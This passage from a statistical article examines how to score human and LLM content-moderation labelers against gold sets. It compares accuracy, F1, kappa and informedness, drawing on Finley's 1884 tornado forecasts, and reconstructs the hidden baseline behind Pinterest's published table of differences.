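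How a team chooses the items to recheck affects the result. It takes the least work to recheck only the items where a labeler and the gold set disagree, which medical researchers call discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, says this is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates. Suppose a reviewer disagrees with the gold set on 200 of 1,000 items. If the specialists who made the gold set recheck those 200 and reverse 20 of their own labels, the reviewer's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. It couldn't have fallen, because nobody rechecked the 800 items where the two agree, and both may be wrong on some of those. If the items to recheck come from one LLM's disagreements with the gold set, the corrections will also favor that LLM over other labelers.

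A team could instead recheck a random sample of all the gold items, without showing the specialists the old labels or any labeler's answers. This would also let the team estimate P and N, although specialists who misread the policy the first time may well misread it again.

### Whether each item has one right answer

All of this assumes that every item has a correct label for the experts to find, but many researchers who study annotation doubt that. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic dialects, summarizes their reasons: disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the items, it can persist as more people rate them, and people's beliefs and identities shape what they consider offensive. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) applies the argument to content moderation and scores models separately on items where annotators agree and items where they don't.

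O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who work at Reddit, argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that even a written policy often permits more than one decision about the same post, so scoring a model by its agreement with human moderators penalizes valid decisions. They had an LLM audit more than 193,000 decisions by a moderation model. The auditor received the post, the rules and the decision, and judged whether the decision followed from the rules and whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.

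In a sample with many contested cases, the model's F1 against the moderators' labels was 54%, but the auditor found 87% of its decisions defensible. The auditor also found about 80% of the model's misses defensible. In roughly 6% of cases, the model and the moderators agreed on a decision that the auditor found indefensible, so a decision can match the moderators' label and still be wrong.

The gap between the 54% F1 score and the 87% defensibility figure is partly due to the choice of metric. F1 ignores posts that both the model and the moderators approve, whereas the defensibility figure covers every decision. The model disagreed with the moderators on 6,760 of the 19,899 decisions in this sample, so simple agreement was 66%, and the comparable gap is 21 points. Approvals are also easier to defend than removals, because a removal needs a rule to support it, while an approval is defensible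 as long as no rule supports removal.

The auditor's verdicts are uncertain as well. When 121 people rated 30 of the cases, the rank correlation between their ratings and the auditor's was 0.66. O'Herlihy and Català also ran the auditor 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, half of which they had picked for being unstable. In 44 of the 100 cases, it called the decision indefensible in between 10% and 90% of runs.

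The main reply to the objection is that a platform wants to know whether annotators follow its policy, not what they personally find offensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls this prescriptive annotation and contrasts it with descriptive annotation, which invites annotators' own views. Under the prescriptive approach, disagreement means that annotators misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate, and a team can fix either. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates projects that need one answer per item from those that study the disagreement itself. Pinterest follows the prescriptive approach. Dobi and colleagues say its LLM's false positives are mostly borderline material that still worsens the experience, but Pinterest counts them as errors because the written policy doesn't cover them.

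Some of Reddit's own evidence supports this reply. O'Herlihy and Català audited 37,286 decisions from the AskReddit community under three versions of its rules. Given only the rules' titles, the auditor found that 18.2% of the decisions could have gone either way. Adding short descriptions cut this to 8.8%, and using the full text with exceptions and examples cut it to 7.4%. More than half of the apparent ambiguity therefore came from leaving out existing rule text.

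Better-worded rules may never remove all disagreement over labels. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) points out that experts can differ even in criminal law, where definitions are strictest. O'Herlihy and Català add that Reddit deliberately keeps its rules flexible, since very specific rules create loopholes and can't anticipate new situations.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) give examples of the remaining disputes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each with safety ratings from 123 people and a gold label from experts. For each rater, they fitted simple rules that predicted the person's ratings and compared those rules with the ones that predicted the gold labels. Some raters had mistakenly marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions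 would help with this. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough.

In the second case the gold label is a new ruling that a labeler couldn't have worked out from the policy. The reply about compliance holds once the specialists have added the ruling to the policy and the labelers have received it. Until then, it would be fairer to mark such items as disputed and score them separately. If 74 of the 1,000 items in the running example allowed either answer, and the reviewer differed from the gold label on half of them, 37 of the reviewer's 200 errors would be defensible. Counting those 37 as correct would raise accuracy from 80% to 83.7%.

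Disputed items can also distort a comparison between people and LLMs. O'Herlihy and Català attribute some disagreements at Reddit to moderators applying unwritten norms while the model kept to the written rules. If a platform's specialists follow such norms when they label the gold set, reviewers who have picked up the same norms will score better than an LLM that has only the written policy. Putting the norms into the prompt would remove that advantage, but the platform would still have to decide whose norms to use, which can differ by age. Oesterling and colleagues found that millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot responded kindly to a flat-earth believer and then changed the subject.

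## Accuracy, F1 and informedness, and what each depends on

Even when nobody disputes the gold labels, a team has to reduce four counts to one number to rank labelers. The choice of number can change which labeler ranks higher, a problem weather forecasters ran into in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

In the spring of that year Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued forecasts, usually twice a day, of whether each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States would have a tornado. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

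| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finley forecast a tornado** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **Finley forecast none** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of the 2,803 occasions, an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. According to a letter to *Science* that August, "An ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote the letter and add that scoring forecasters by accuracy rewards them for never predicting the event that matters.

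Finley did have some skill, though. If he had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have come true, but 28 did.

The same thing happens with moderation labels. If 1% of the items in a random sample are violating, the reviewer from the running example (recall 75%, false-positive rate 13.1%) would have an accuracy of about 87%, while a vendor whose staff approved everything unread would have 99%.

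### Peirce's measure

In November 1884 the logician Charles Sanders Peirce proposed scoring Finley's tornado forecasts by what is now called informedness, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Finley predicted 54.9% of the tornadoes and raised a false alarm on 2.6% of the other occasions, so his informedness was 52.3 percentage points. A forecaster who always predicts no tornado scores zero.

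Peirce reached the formula by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes a fraction i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random makes the rest. Say the guesser predicts a tornado a fraction g of the time. The infallible forecaster catches every tornado and the guesser catches a fraction g of them, while only the guesser raises false alarms. So

recall = i + (1 − i)·g

false-positive rate = (1 − i)·g

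and subtracting the second line from the first leaves i. Finley's record is what one would expect if an infallible forecaster had made 52.3% of the forecasts and a guesser who predicted tornadoes 5.5% of the time had made the others. The reviewer in the running example has an informedness of 61.9 points, equivalent to knowing the right answer for about 62% of the items and flagging about 34% of the rest at random. No real reviewer works like that, of course, but it gives the number a concrete meaning.

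Finley's figures for separate periods show how little accuracy can reveal when the event is rare. The informedness column here comes from the counts that Murphy reprints:

| Forecasts | Occasions with a tornado | Accuracy | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 13 | 94.3% | 41 points |
| April, 8-hour | 14 | 98.2% | 77 points |
| May, 8-hour | 14 | 98.6% | 57 points |
| May, 16-hour | 10 | 95.2% | 26 points |

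Accuracy varies by about 4 points, while informedness varies by 51. Finley's 8-hour forecasts had slightly higher accuracy in May than in April because he raised 2 false alarms instead of 14, but he caught 8 of 14 tornadoes instead of 11. With so few tornadoes, luck could explain much of that difference.

Several people have reinvented Peirce's measure. Youden (1950) proposed it in *Index for rating diagnostic tests* as an objective way to rate medical tests that are only partly successful, and medical researchers still call it Youden's J. Meteorologists call it the Peirce skill score or the true skill statistic. The computer scientist David Powers derived it from betting and named it "informedness". Against a bookmaker who offers fair odds, a guesser breaks even in the long run, while a bettor who always knows the outcome always wins. Informedness measures a bettor's edge. Powers (2020),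 in *Evaluation*, first published in 2011, defines it as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess.

The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, a contemporary of Peirce, complained that Peirce's method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled", meaning precision. Of Finley's tornado forecasts, 72% were false alarms, but they barely affect Peirce's score because it divides them by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Doolittle proposed multiplying informedness by what is now called markedness, which is precision plus negative precision minus one. For Finley this gives 0.523 × 0.271, or about 0.142. Another critic, Henry Farquhar, replied that one factor measures how well the forecasts cover the tornadoes and the other how often the forecasts come true. He thought either was proper on its own. Ebert and Milne side with Peirce and argue that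 his is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events.

### How the violating share moves the other metrics

Let x be the violating share of the gold set, r a labeler's recall and f its false-positive rate. Then

accuracy = x·r + (1 − x)·(1 − f).

Accuracy is therefore an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative cases respectively. In Finley's data, recall counts for 1.8% and specificity for 98.2%. If he had caught all 51 tornadoes with the same number of false alarms, his accuracy would have risen only to 97.4%, still below that of always forecasting no tornado.

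Precision and F1 also contain x:

precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

F1 = 2x·r / (x + x·r + (1 − x)·f)

The next table applies these formulas to the invented reviewer. Recall stays at 75% and the false-positive rate at 13.1%, and only the mix of items changes. The last column gives the F1 of a labeler that flags everything.

| Violating share | Accuracy | Precision | F1 | Kappa | Informedness | F1 of flagging everything |
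|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86.8% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 0.08 | 61.9 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 85.7% | 38.9% | 51.2% | 0.44 | 61.9 | 18.2% |
| 50% | 81.0% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 0.62 | 61.9 | 66.7% |
| 58% | 80.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% | 0.60 | 61.9 | 73.4% |
| 90% | 76.2% | 98.1% | 85.0% | 0.32 | 61.9 | 94.7% |

A reader who saw only precision might think the top row described a very poor reviewer and the bottom row an excellent one. As violations become more common, accuracy falls while precision and F1 rise, so an unchanged labeler can appear to get worse on accuracy and improve on F1 when a new version of the gold set contains a larger share of violations.

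In the running example, flagging all 1,000 items gives an F1 of 0.73 and an informedness of zero. That F1 would look respectable in a table that didn't include flagging everything as a baseline. When 90% of the items are violating, flagging everything has a higher F1 than the reviewer, 0.947 compared with 0.850.

According to Ebert and Milne, the underlying weakness is that a guesser's F1 depends on the data. The reviewer's F1 of 51% reflects real skill on a set with 10% violations, but tossing a coin for each item would give an F1 of 50% on an evenly split set.

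F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. Finley's F1 is 37% when tornadoes are the positive class and 98% when their absence is. Macro-F1, the average of the two, removes this dependence, but both scores still depend on how common each class is. Informedness is the same whichever class counts as positive.

F1 can be justified when the number of true negatives is unknown, a point for which Ebert and Milne quote the statistician Ian Jolliffe. For instance, a team that searched a platform for violations might not have counted the harmless posts it passed over, and F1 doesn't need that count. A gold set provides the count, so a team that has a gold set has no reason to leave the count out.

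Kappa also varies in the table, even though it corrects for chance. Ebert and Milne, who discuss kappa under its meteorological name, the Heidke skill score, explain why it differs from informedness. The reviewer labels 800 items correctly. A guesser who flagged the same number of items would get about 498 right, a difference of about 302. Kappa divides that difference by the 502 items the guesser would get wrong, which gives 0.60. Informedness divides it by the corresponding difference for a perfect labeler, who would flag 580 items and get all 1,000 right. A guesser who flagged 580 would get about 513 right, so the difference is 487 and informedness is 302/487, or 0.62.

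Informedness is independent of the class shares only if the items within each class stay equally hard. Suppose 400 of the 580 violations are blatant and 180 are subtle, and the reviewer catches 360 of the blatant and 75 of the subtle violations. If the next version of the gold set has equal numbers of blatant and subtle violations, recall falls from 75% to about 66%, and informedness also falls by 9 points. No metric calculated from the four counts can correct for this.

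### Balanced accuracy

Some teams report balanced accuracy instead, the plain average of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f)/2 = (informedness + 1)/2

The reviewer's balanced accuracy is 81.0%. A guesser scores 50% on balanced accuracy and zero on informedness, and a 4-point gap in informedness equals a 2-point gap in balanced accuracy, so readers need to know which measure a table shows. The two measures always rank labelers in the same order. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because it looks like ordinary accuracy and standard software already calculates it.

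On an evenly split gold set, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so it ranks labelers exactly as informedness does. On other sets, the two rankings can differ. Suppose a stricter labeler has a recall higher by Δr and a false-positive rate higher by Δf than a more lenient one. The stricter labeler has the higher informedness if Δr is greater than Δf, and the higher accuracy if x·Δr is greater than (1 − x)·Δf, where x is the share of items that are violating. The two metrics therefore disagree when Δr/Δf lies between 1 and (1 − x)/x. In the running example, where 58% of the items are violating, this range is narrow, from 0.72 to 1. With 8.3% violating, it runs from 1 to 11, and many realistic choices between a stricter and a more lenient labeler fall inside it.

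Weighting recall and false-positive rate equally is still a choice, because it implies a ratio between how serious the two errors are. In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) doubts that this ratio matches what decision-makers want.

### The argument from measured prevalence

Collot and colleagues prefer informedness for a more specific reason. Their team at Meta uses AI or human judges to estimate and compare how often different AI models break a rule. A platform does much the same when it compares the prevalence of violations in two countries or two months.

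If a fraction x of the items are truly violating, the labeler flags a share r of those and a share f of the rest. The measured prevalence is

y = r·x + f·(1 − x) = f + (r − f)·x.

When x rises by some amount, y rises by that amount times r − f, so every measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the labeler's informedness. If prevalence is 10% in one country and 6% in another, the invented reviewer would measure 19.3% and 16.8%. Both figures are far too high, but the true gap of 4 points is measured as about 2.5 points, or 62% of its true size.

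Peirce's imaginary guesser also explains the size of the error in each figure. Measured prevalence is a weighted average of the true prevalence and the guesser's flagging rate, with informedness as the weight on the true prevalence. The reviewer's guesser flags 34% of items, so the reviewer overestimates any prevalence below 34% and underestimates any above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same kind of crossover point for LLMs that grade other models' answers. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overestimates a model's accuracy whenever the true figure is below 75%. A team that knows both error rates can correct the estimate.

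Collot and colleagues give two cases from Meta's own work. Each compares two judges on a gold set of 1,000 items, and in each the stricter judge has the higher informedness:

| Gold set | Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | F1 | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3% violating | Stricter | 75.9% | 14.5% | 84.7% | 45.2% | 61.4 |
| 8.3% violating | More lenient | 56.6% | 7.5% | 89.5% | 47.2% | 49.1 |
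| 20% violating | Stricter | 25.0% | 2.5% | 83.0% | 37.0% | 22.5 |
| 20% violating | More lenient | 20.0% | 0% | 84.0% | 33.3% | 20.0 |

A team that went by accuracy would choose the more lenient judge on both the set with 8.3% violating items and the set with 20%, while a team that went by F1 would choose it only on the 8.3% set. Collot and colleagues call the more lenient judge the wrong choice in both cases because it shrinks true differences more.

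### Allowing for noise

That verdict considers only the size of the measured difference. Whether a team can detect a difference also depends on how much the measured figures vary by chance. If the team labels n items from each of two populations with similar prevalence, the measured difference has a standard error of about √(2y(1 − y)/n). Dividing the expected difference by this shows that, for a given true difference and number of items, the strength of the signal is proportional to

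J / √(y(1 − y)),

where J is informedness written as a fraction. A labeler that flags very few items has a small y and therefore less noise, which can make up for a lower J.

On the set with 20% violating items, the stricter judge flags 7% of the items and has a ratio of 0.88, while the more lenient judge flags 4% and has a ratio of 1.02. Suppose two AI models break the rule in 18% and 22% of their responses, and each judge labels 5,000 responses from each model. The stricter judge would measure a difference of 0.90 points with a standard error of 0.51, and the more lenient judge would measure 0.80 points with a standard error of 0.39. The more lenient judge is therefore better at telling these two models apart, even though its informedness is lower, and the stricter judge would have to label about a third more responses to do as well.

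On the set where 8.3% of items are violating, the ratios are nearly equal, at 1.55 for the stricter judge and 1.53 for the more lenient one, even though the judges' informedness differs by 12 points.

Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of a corrected estimate contains the same ratio. Its main term is y(1 − y)/n divided by J squared, and further terms allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The effect also appears in *Assessment of the required performance*, a study of diagnostic tests for intestinal worms, which calculates how many people a health program must test to decide whether to change its treatment policy. A test with perfect sensitivity and 96% specificity requires 285 people, while one with 96% sensitivity and perfect specificity requires 209, although both have an informedness of 96 points.

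Powers shows that the ordinary correlation between a labeler's answers and the gold labels is the square root of informedness times markedness, so Doolittle's product of 1885 is the square of that correlation. The correlation also equals J/√(y(1 − y)) multiplied by √(x(1 − x)). Since √(x(1 − x)) is the same for all labelers tested on the same gold set, ranking them by correlation ranks them by their power to detect differences at that set's violating share.

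*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) covers the case where a team uses a small sample of human labels to correct an LLM's scores. The squared correlation between the human labels and the LLM's scores determines how much the LLM's labels add. Based on simulations, Arawjo suggests aiming for at least 0.4 and not using the LLM below 0.2. By this rule, none of the four judges from Meta would be worth using this way, since their squared correlations range from 0.12 to 0.18. The invented reviewer's squared correlation is 0.37 on the running example's gold set.

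Correlation has a drawback that informedness lacks, because it changes with the violating share. For this purpose it has to, as the labeler that detects differences best at one prevalence may not be the best at another. The next table compares the invented reviewer with a cautious labeler that has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%, and so an informedness of 58. It shows J/√(y(1 − y)) for each:

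| True prevalence | Reviewer (informedness 62) | Cautious labeler (informedness 58) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.80 | 3.66 |
| 10% | 1.57 | 2.16 |
| 30% | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| 58% | 1.24 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.34 | 1.16 |

On a gold set with 58% violating items, the reviewer looks slightly better than the cautious labeler by either measure. At a prevalence of 1%, which is closer to what platforms report, the cautious labeler needs only about a quarter as many labels to detect the same change. Nearly everything the reviewer flags at that prevalence is a false alarm, which makes changes in the number of violations harder to detect. A team that wants to track prevalence should therefore take recall and the false-positive rate from the gold set and calculate the ratio at the prevalence it expects.

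Informedness still matters for detecting differences, and the smallest detectable difference grows faster as informedness falls. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* examined a trial with 2,512 patients in which software reads medical records to check whether doctors discussed the goals of care. If the software made no errors, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points between its two groups. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, an informedness of 60, the formula above gives a smallest detectable difference of about 9 points, and the published calculation also gives a figure under 10.

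Informedness is also more useful when there are so many labels that chance hardly matters. With millions of labels, any labeler better than guessing will detect a real difference. The main danger is then a false difference that more labels won't remove, and this does less harm when higher informedness makes the true difference show up larger. In the example with two AI models, a half-point shift in both judges' figures from something unrelated to violations would equal 56% of the stricter judge's measured difference and 63% of the more lenient judge's. But a judge with no false positives may be less prone to such shifts.

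### What the simulation tests

Collot and colleagues support their argument with 100,000 simulated scenarios. In each, three judges try to rank five AI models whose true violation rates lie between 1% and 50%. The best judge is the one that puts the most pairs of models in the right order. The simulation then scores the judges on a gold set and checks whether the judge with the highest score on each metric is in fact the best one:

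| Metric used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

Balanced accuracy remained the best of the four metrics when the number of labels varied. When violations became very rare in the gold set, the loss from choosing by accuracy more than doubled. The main text gives 200 responses per model and 800 gold items, but the appendix gives 2,000 of each, so it's unclear how noisy the simulated comparisons were.

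The way the simulation creates its judges matters more. It draws each judge's recall and false-positive rate independently and at random, so half of the judges flag harmless responses more often than violating ones, which is worse than guessing. Seven scenarios in eight contain at least one such judge. These judges tend to rank the models in reverse order. Nobody would shortlist one, but it can still have a higher F1 than a useful judge. On an evenly split gold set, a judge with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 97% has an F1 of 65%, while a useful judge with 50% and 10% has an F1 of 62.5%. Some of balanced accuracy's advantage must come from rejecting judges like this, but the published results don't show how much.

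Two judges drawn this way also differ in informedness by 47 points on average, compared with 12 and 2.5 points in Meta's two real cases. When judges are that far apart, the one with the highest informedness will usually also have the strongest signal, even after allowing for noise. The simulation doesn't include correlation among its metrics. It is good evidence against choosing judges by F1, or by accuracy on an unbalanced set, but it doesn't settle whether informedness is the best guide when two decent candidates are close.

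Collot and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A single score hides the kind of errors a judge makes, so the judge with the best balanced accuracy may not provide the very high recall a safety team may need. *Beyond accuracy* illustrates this with two medical tests that both have an informedness of 75 points. When 20% of patients have the disease, one test's errors are mostly false positives, while the other makes fewer errors, split about evenly between false positives and missed cases. At 30%, the second test's errors shift toward missed cases, although its informedness is still 75. Collot and colleagues also note, as Arawjo does, that methods for correcting a judge's estimates save much human labeling only when the judge's labels correlate highly with the true ones.

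They also assume that a judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same for every model it assesses, and acknowledge that LLM judges may favor their own answers or those of related models. A platform comparing two countries or two months makes the equivalent assumption that its labeler does equally well in both. At low prevalence, even a slight violation of this assumption is serious. If prevalence stayed at 1% but a new meme format raised the invented reviewer's false-positive rate from 13.1% to 13.6%, measured prevalence would rise by half a point, and true prevalence would seem to have nearly doubled, to 1.8%. Good agreement with human labels doesn't rule out this kind of error. In one of Arawjo's simulations of biased judges, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 led statistical tests to report a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

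Balanced accuracy needs caution when labels have more than two values, such as a four-level severity scale. It averages the recall for each level, giving every level equal weight however rare it is. If only 10 gold items belong to the most severe level, one changed answer there moves the overall score by 2.5 points, as much as 25 changed answers would on a level with 250 items.

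## Reading a table of differences from one human reviewer

Pinterest has published most of these metrics for ten labelers, but not the scores themselves. Tian and colleagues set the result of one human review to zero and give every other labeler's result as a difference from it. These are the main columns for the adult-content gold set:

| Labeler | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate | Informedness |
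|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer (baseline) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +2.5 | +4.0 | +3.4 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (min FPR) | −6.7 | −18.1 | +17.3 | −1.2 | +39.9 | −22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (balanced) | −10.9 | −23.0 | +22.6 | −2.7 | +57.2 | −34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (min FPR) | −7.0 | −19.0 | +19.5 | −1.0 | +43.5 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | −6.9 | −19.8 | +22.5 | −0.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |
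| GPT-4.1 (balanced) | −3.2 | −10.9 | +9.0 | −0.5 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o (balanced) | −4.1 | −10.8 | +6.6 | −1.5 | +18.9 | −12.3 |
| GPT-5 (min FPR) | −5.8 | −1.0 | −10.3 | −6.8 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-5 (balanced) | +0.9 | −8.2 | +13.5 | +3.1 | +16.5 | −3.0 |

The last eight rows show LLMs from Google (Gemini) and OpenAI (GPT). The words in brackets name the prompt used. The "min FPR" prompt is meant to keep false positives low, and the "balanced" prompt is meant to balance false positives against false negatives. A plus sign means an improvement in every column except the false-positive rate. None of the rows describes Pinterest's live systems, which combine several labelers, according to Tian and colleagues.

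### What the zero stands for

Pinterest publishes differences mainly for confidentiality. Dobi and colleagues say the company keeps secret how well its models perform on particular policies. Differences also suit a gold set full of edge cases. An accuracy of 76% might alarm a reader who doesn't know how hard the items are, but "four points below a trained reviewer on the same items" is easier to interpret.

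In their results, Dobi and colleagues define zero as a single review by a trained professional who isn't a policy expert. This is the cheapest human label a platform can buy, so it is a natural baseline for an LLM. The baseline probably doesn't describe any one person, since a platform that collects one review per item will usually spread the items over many reviewers, some better than the baseline and some worse.

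The table's zero point also changes whenever the human reviewers' performance does. If Pinterest retrained its reviewers and their informedness rose by 5 points, every LLM's entry would fall by 5 points, even if the LLMs gave the same answers. For the same reason, an entry of −3 on one policy may reflect higher informedness than an entry of +3 on another policy where the reviewers do worse.

Subtracting one row from another in the same table cancels out the reviewer's scores, so we can tell that GPT-4.1's recall is 2.4 points higher than GPT-4o's and its false-positive rate is 1.1 points higher. Tian and colleagues prefer GPT-4.1, citing its higher recall and smaller deficit in informedness, but the gap in informedness is only 1.3 points and they publish no margins of error.

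### Percentage points or percentages

In the caption to their table, Tian and colleagues describe the entries as percentage point differences, but in the text they write of a "22.5% gain in recall" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and a false-positive rate that "increases by 47.7%". Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021) gives the usual definition of a percentage change as the later number divided by the earlier one, minus one, times 100. By that definition, a 22.5% gain would raise a recall of 75% to 91.9%, while a gain of 22.5 points would raise it to 97.5%. The gap is far larger for the false-positive rate, where a 47.7% increase would raise a rate of 13% to about 19%, and an increase of 47.7 points would raise it to about 61%.

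The columns omitted above show that the entries are differences in percentage points, not relative changes. One of those columns, negative recall, has the same entries as the false-positive rate with the signs reversed, such as −47.7 and +47.7. The two rates add up to 100%, so when one rises, the other falls by the same number of percentage points. Relative changes would match in size only if both rates started at the same value, 50%.

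Recall and the miss rate mirror each other in the same way, so the reviewer's recall would also have to be 50%. A reviewer with those rates would do no better than chance, so informedness would start at zero, and a relative change from zero is undefined. The entries must therefore be percentage points.

Dobi and colleagues make the same mistake when they summarize this work. They write that an LLM came within about 3.2% of human accuracy and 0.5% of human F1, and call both figures relative differences. The figures match the GPT-4.1 row, so they are also percentage points. The mistake makes little difference for accuracy and F1, since a drop of 3.2 points from an accuracy of 80% is a relative fall of 4%. The choice of columns matters more, because it leaves out that GPT-4.1 wrongly flags 20 more of every 100 acceptable items than the reviewer does and that its informedness is 11 points lower.

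Targets need a clear unit too. Tian and colleagues suggest, as an example of a standard for releasing a prompt, an informedness 5% higher than a non-expert human's. If the human's informedness is 62, the target is about 65 if they mean a relative increase and 67 if they mean points. All eight LLM rows are below 62.

### Recovering the violating share

The formulas for the metrics relate the columns to one another, so a reader can check the table and work out some of what Pinterest left out. In the simplest check, the difference in informedness must, by definition, equal the difference in recall minus the difference in false-positive rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt, 22.6 − 57.2 is −34.6, as published. The other rows also agree, apart from a rounding gap of 0.1 in the two rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

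Accuracy brings in the violating share of the gold set, x, as the weight on recall. If two labelers judge the same items, then

ΔAccuracy = x·ΔRecall − (1 − x)·ΔFPR,

where Δ stands for the difference from the reviewer. Solving for x gives

x = (ΔAccuracy + ΔFPR) / (ΔRecall + ΔFPR).

The reviewer's own scores cancel, so x can be calculated from the published differences alone. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt, x = (−10.9 + 57.2)/(22.6 + 57.2) = 46.3/79.8 = 58.0%. All eight LLM rows give values between 57.9% and 58.3%. So about 58% of the items in the set, which Tian and colleagues call well balanced, are violating.

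The row for the majority of three reviewers gives 0.8/1.2, or 67%, which is consistent with the others because each published entry may be off by 0.05 from rounding. With such small numbers, the true result could be anywhere from 58% to 75%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for studies that report accuracy, sensitivity and specificity directly, and rounding causes the same problem there. In one of its invented examples, the three scores are 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90, and after allowing for rounding the share of positive cases could be anything from 0 to 100%. The formula works well only if sensitivity and specificity are far apart. For a table of differences, the changes in recall and specificity have to be far apart, as they are for the LLMs, which mostly gain recall and lose specificity.

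*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) turns this kind of check into a general test of whether an experiment could have produced its reported scores. The test is stricter when a study publishes the number of items in each class, because a reader can then try every possible count of true positives and true negatives. Baygin and colleagues use this method to show that an accuracy of 0.9133 in one of their examples is impossible and that the nearest possible value is 0.9150. Pinterest doesn't publish its counts, so a reader can apply only the looser checks to its table.

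### Reconstructing the reviewer's scores

The table also contains enough information to estimate the reviewer's own recall and false-positive rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt has a recall 22.6 points above the reviewer's. Since recall can't exceed 100%, the reviewer's is at most 77.4%. By the same reasoning, the reviewer's false-positive rate is at most 42.8%.

Precision narrows this down much further, because its difference depends on where the reviewer started. A labeler that adds 200 wrong flags loses a lot of precision if it had few before, and less if it had many. The same is true of negative precision, the share of passed items that are non-violating, which Pinterest also reports. A reader can therefore guess the reviewer's two rates, add the published differences to get an LLM's rates, calculate both precisions with a violating share of 58%, and compare the gap with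 the published one. Here are three such guesses:

| Guess for the reviewer | GPT-5 balanced, precision | Gemini 2.5 Pro balanced, precision | Gemini 2.5 Pro balanced, negative precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 65%, false-positive rate 15% | −8.2 | −19.8 | +4.6 |
| Recall 75%, false-positive rate 20% | −6.8 | −17.3 | +20.5 |
| Recall 75%, false-positive rate 13% | −8.3 | −19.9 | +20.3 |
| Published difference | −8.2 | −19.8 | +20.5 |

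The first guess matches both precision figures exactly but misses negative precision by about 16 points. The second matches negative precision but misses the other two figures. Only the third comes close on all three. The recall estimate is firmer than the false-positive rate estimate, because raising recall to 76% would raise the last figure to +22.6, while raising the false-positive rate to 14% would change the middle figure only to −19.5.

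Pinterest hasn't confirmed this reconstruction. The running example uses the same recall (75%) and false-positive rate (13.1%), so its invented reviewer can stand in for Pinterest's. The total of 1,000 items is still invented, because the size of the set can't be worked out from the differences.

With the running example's counts, each row of differences becomes a number of violations caught and a number of wrong flags. The next table does this for three rows and compares the resulting differences with the published ones, which stand in brackets:

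| Labeler | Violations caught (of 580) | Wrong flags (of 420) | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 435 | 55 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (balanced) | 566 | 255 | −7.0 (−6.9) | −19.9 (−19.8) | −0.6 (−0.5) |
| GPT-5 (balanced) | 513 | 124 | +0.9 (+0.9) | −8.3 (−8.2) | +3.0 (+3.1) |
| GPT-5 (min FPR) | 375 | 53 | −5.8 (−5.8) | −1.1 (−1.0) | −6.9 (−6.8) |

The F1 column and the last row agree to within 0.1, although neither was used to choose the reviewer's rates. Precision agrees equally well in the six rows not shown here.

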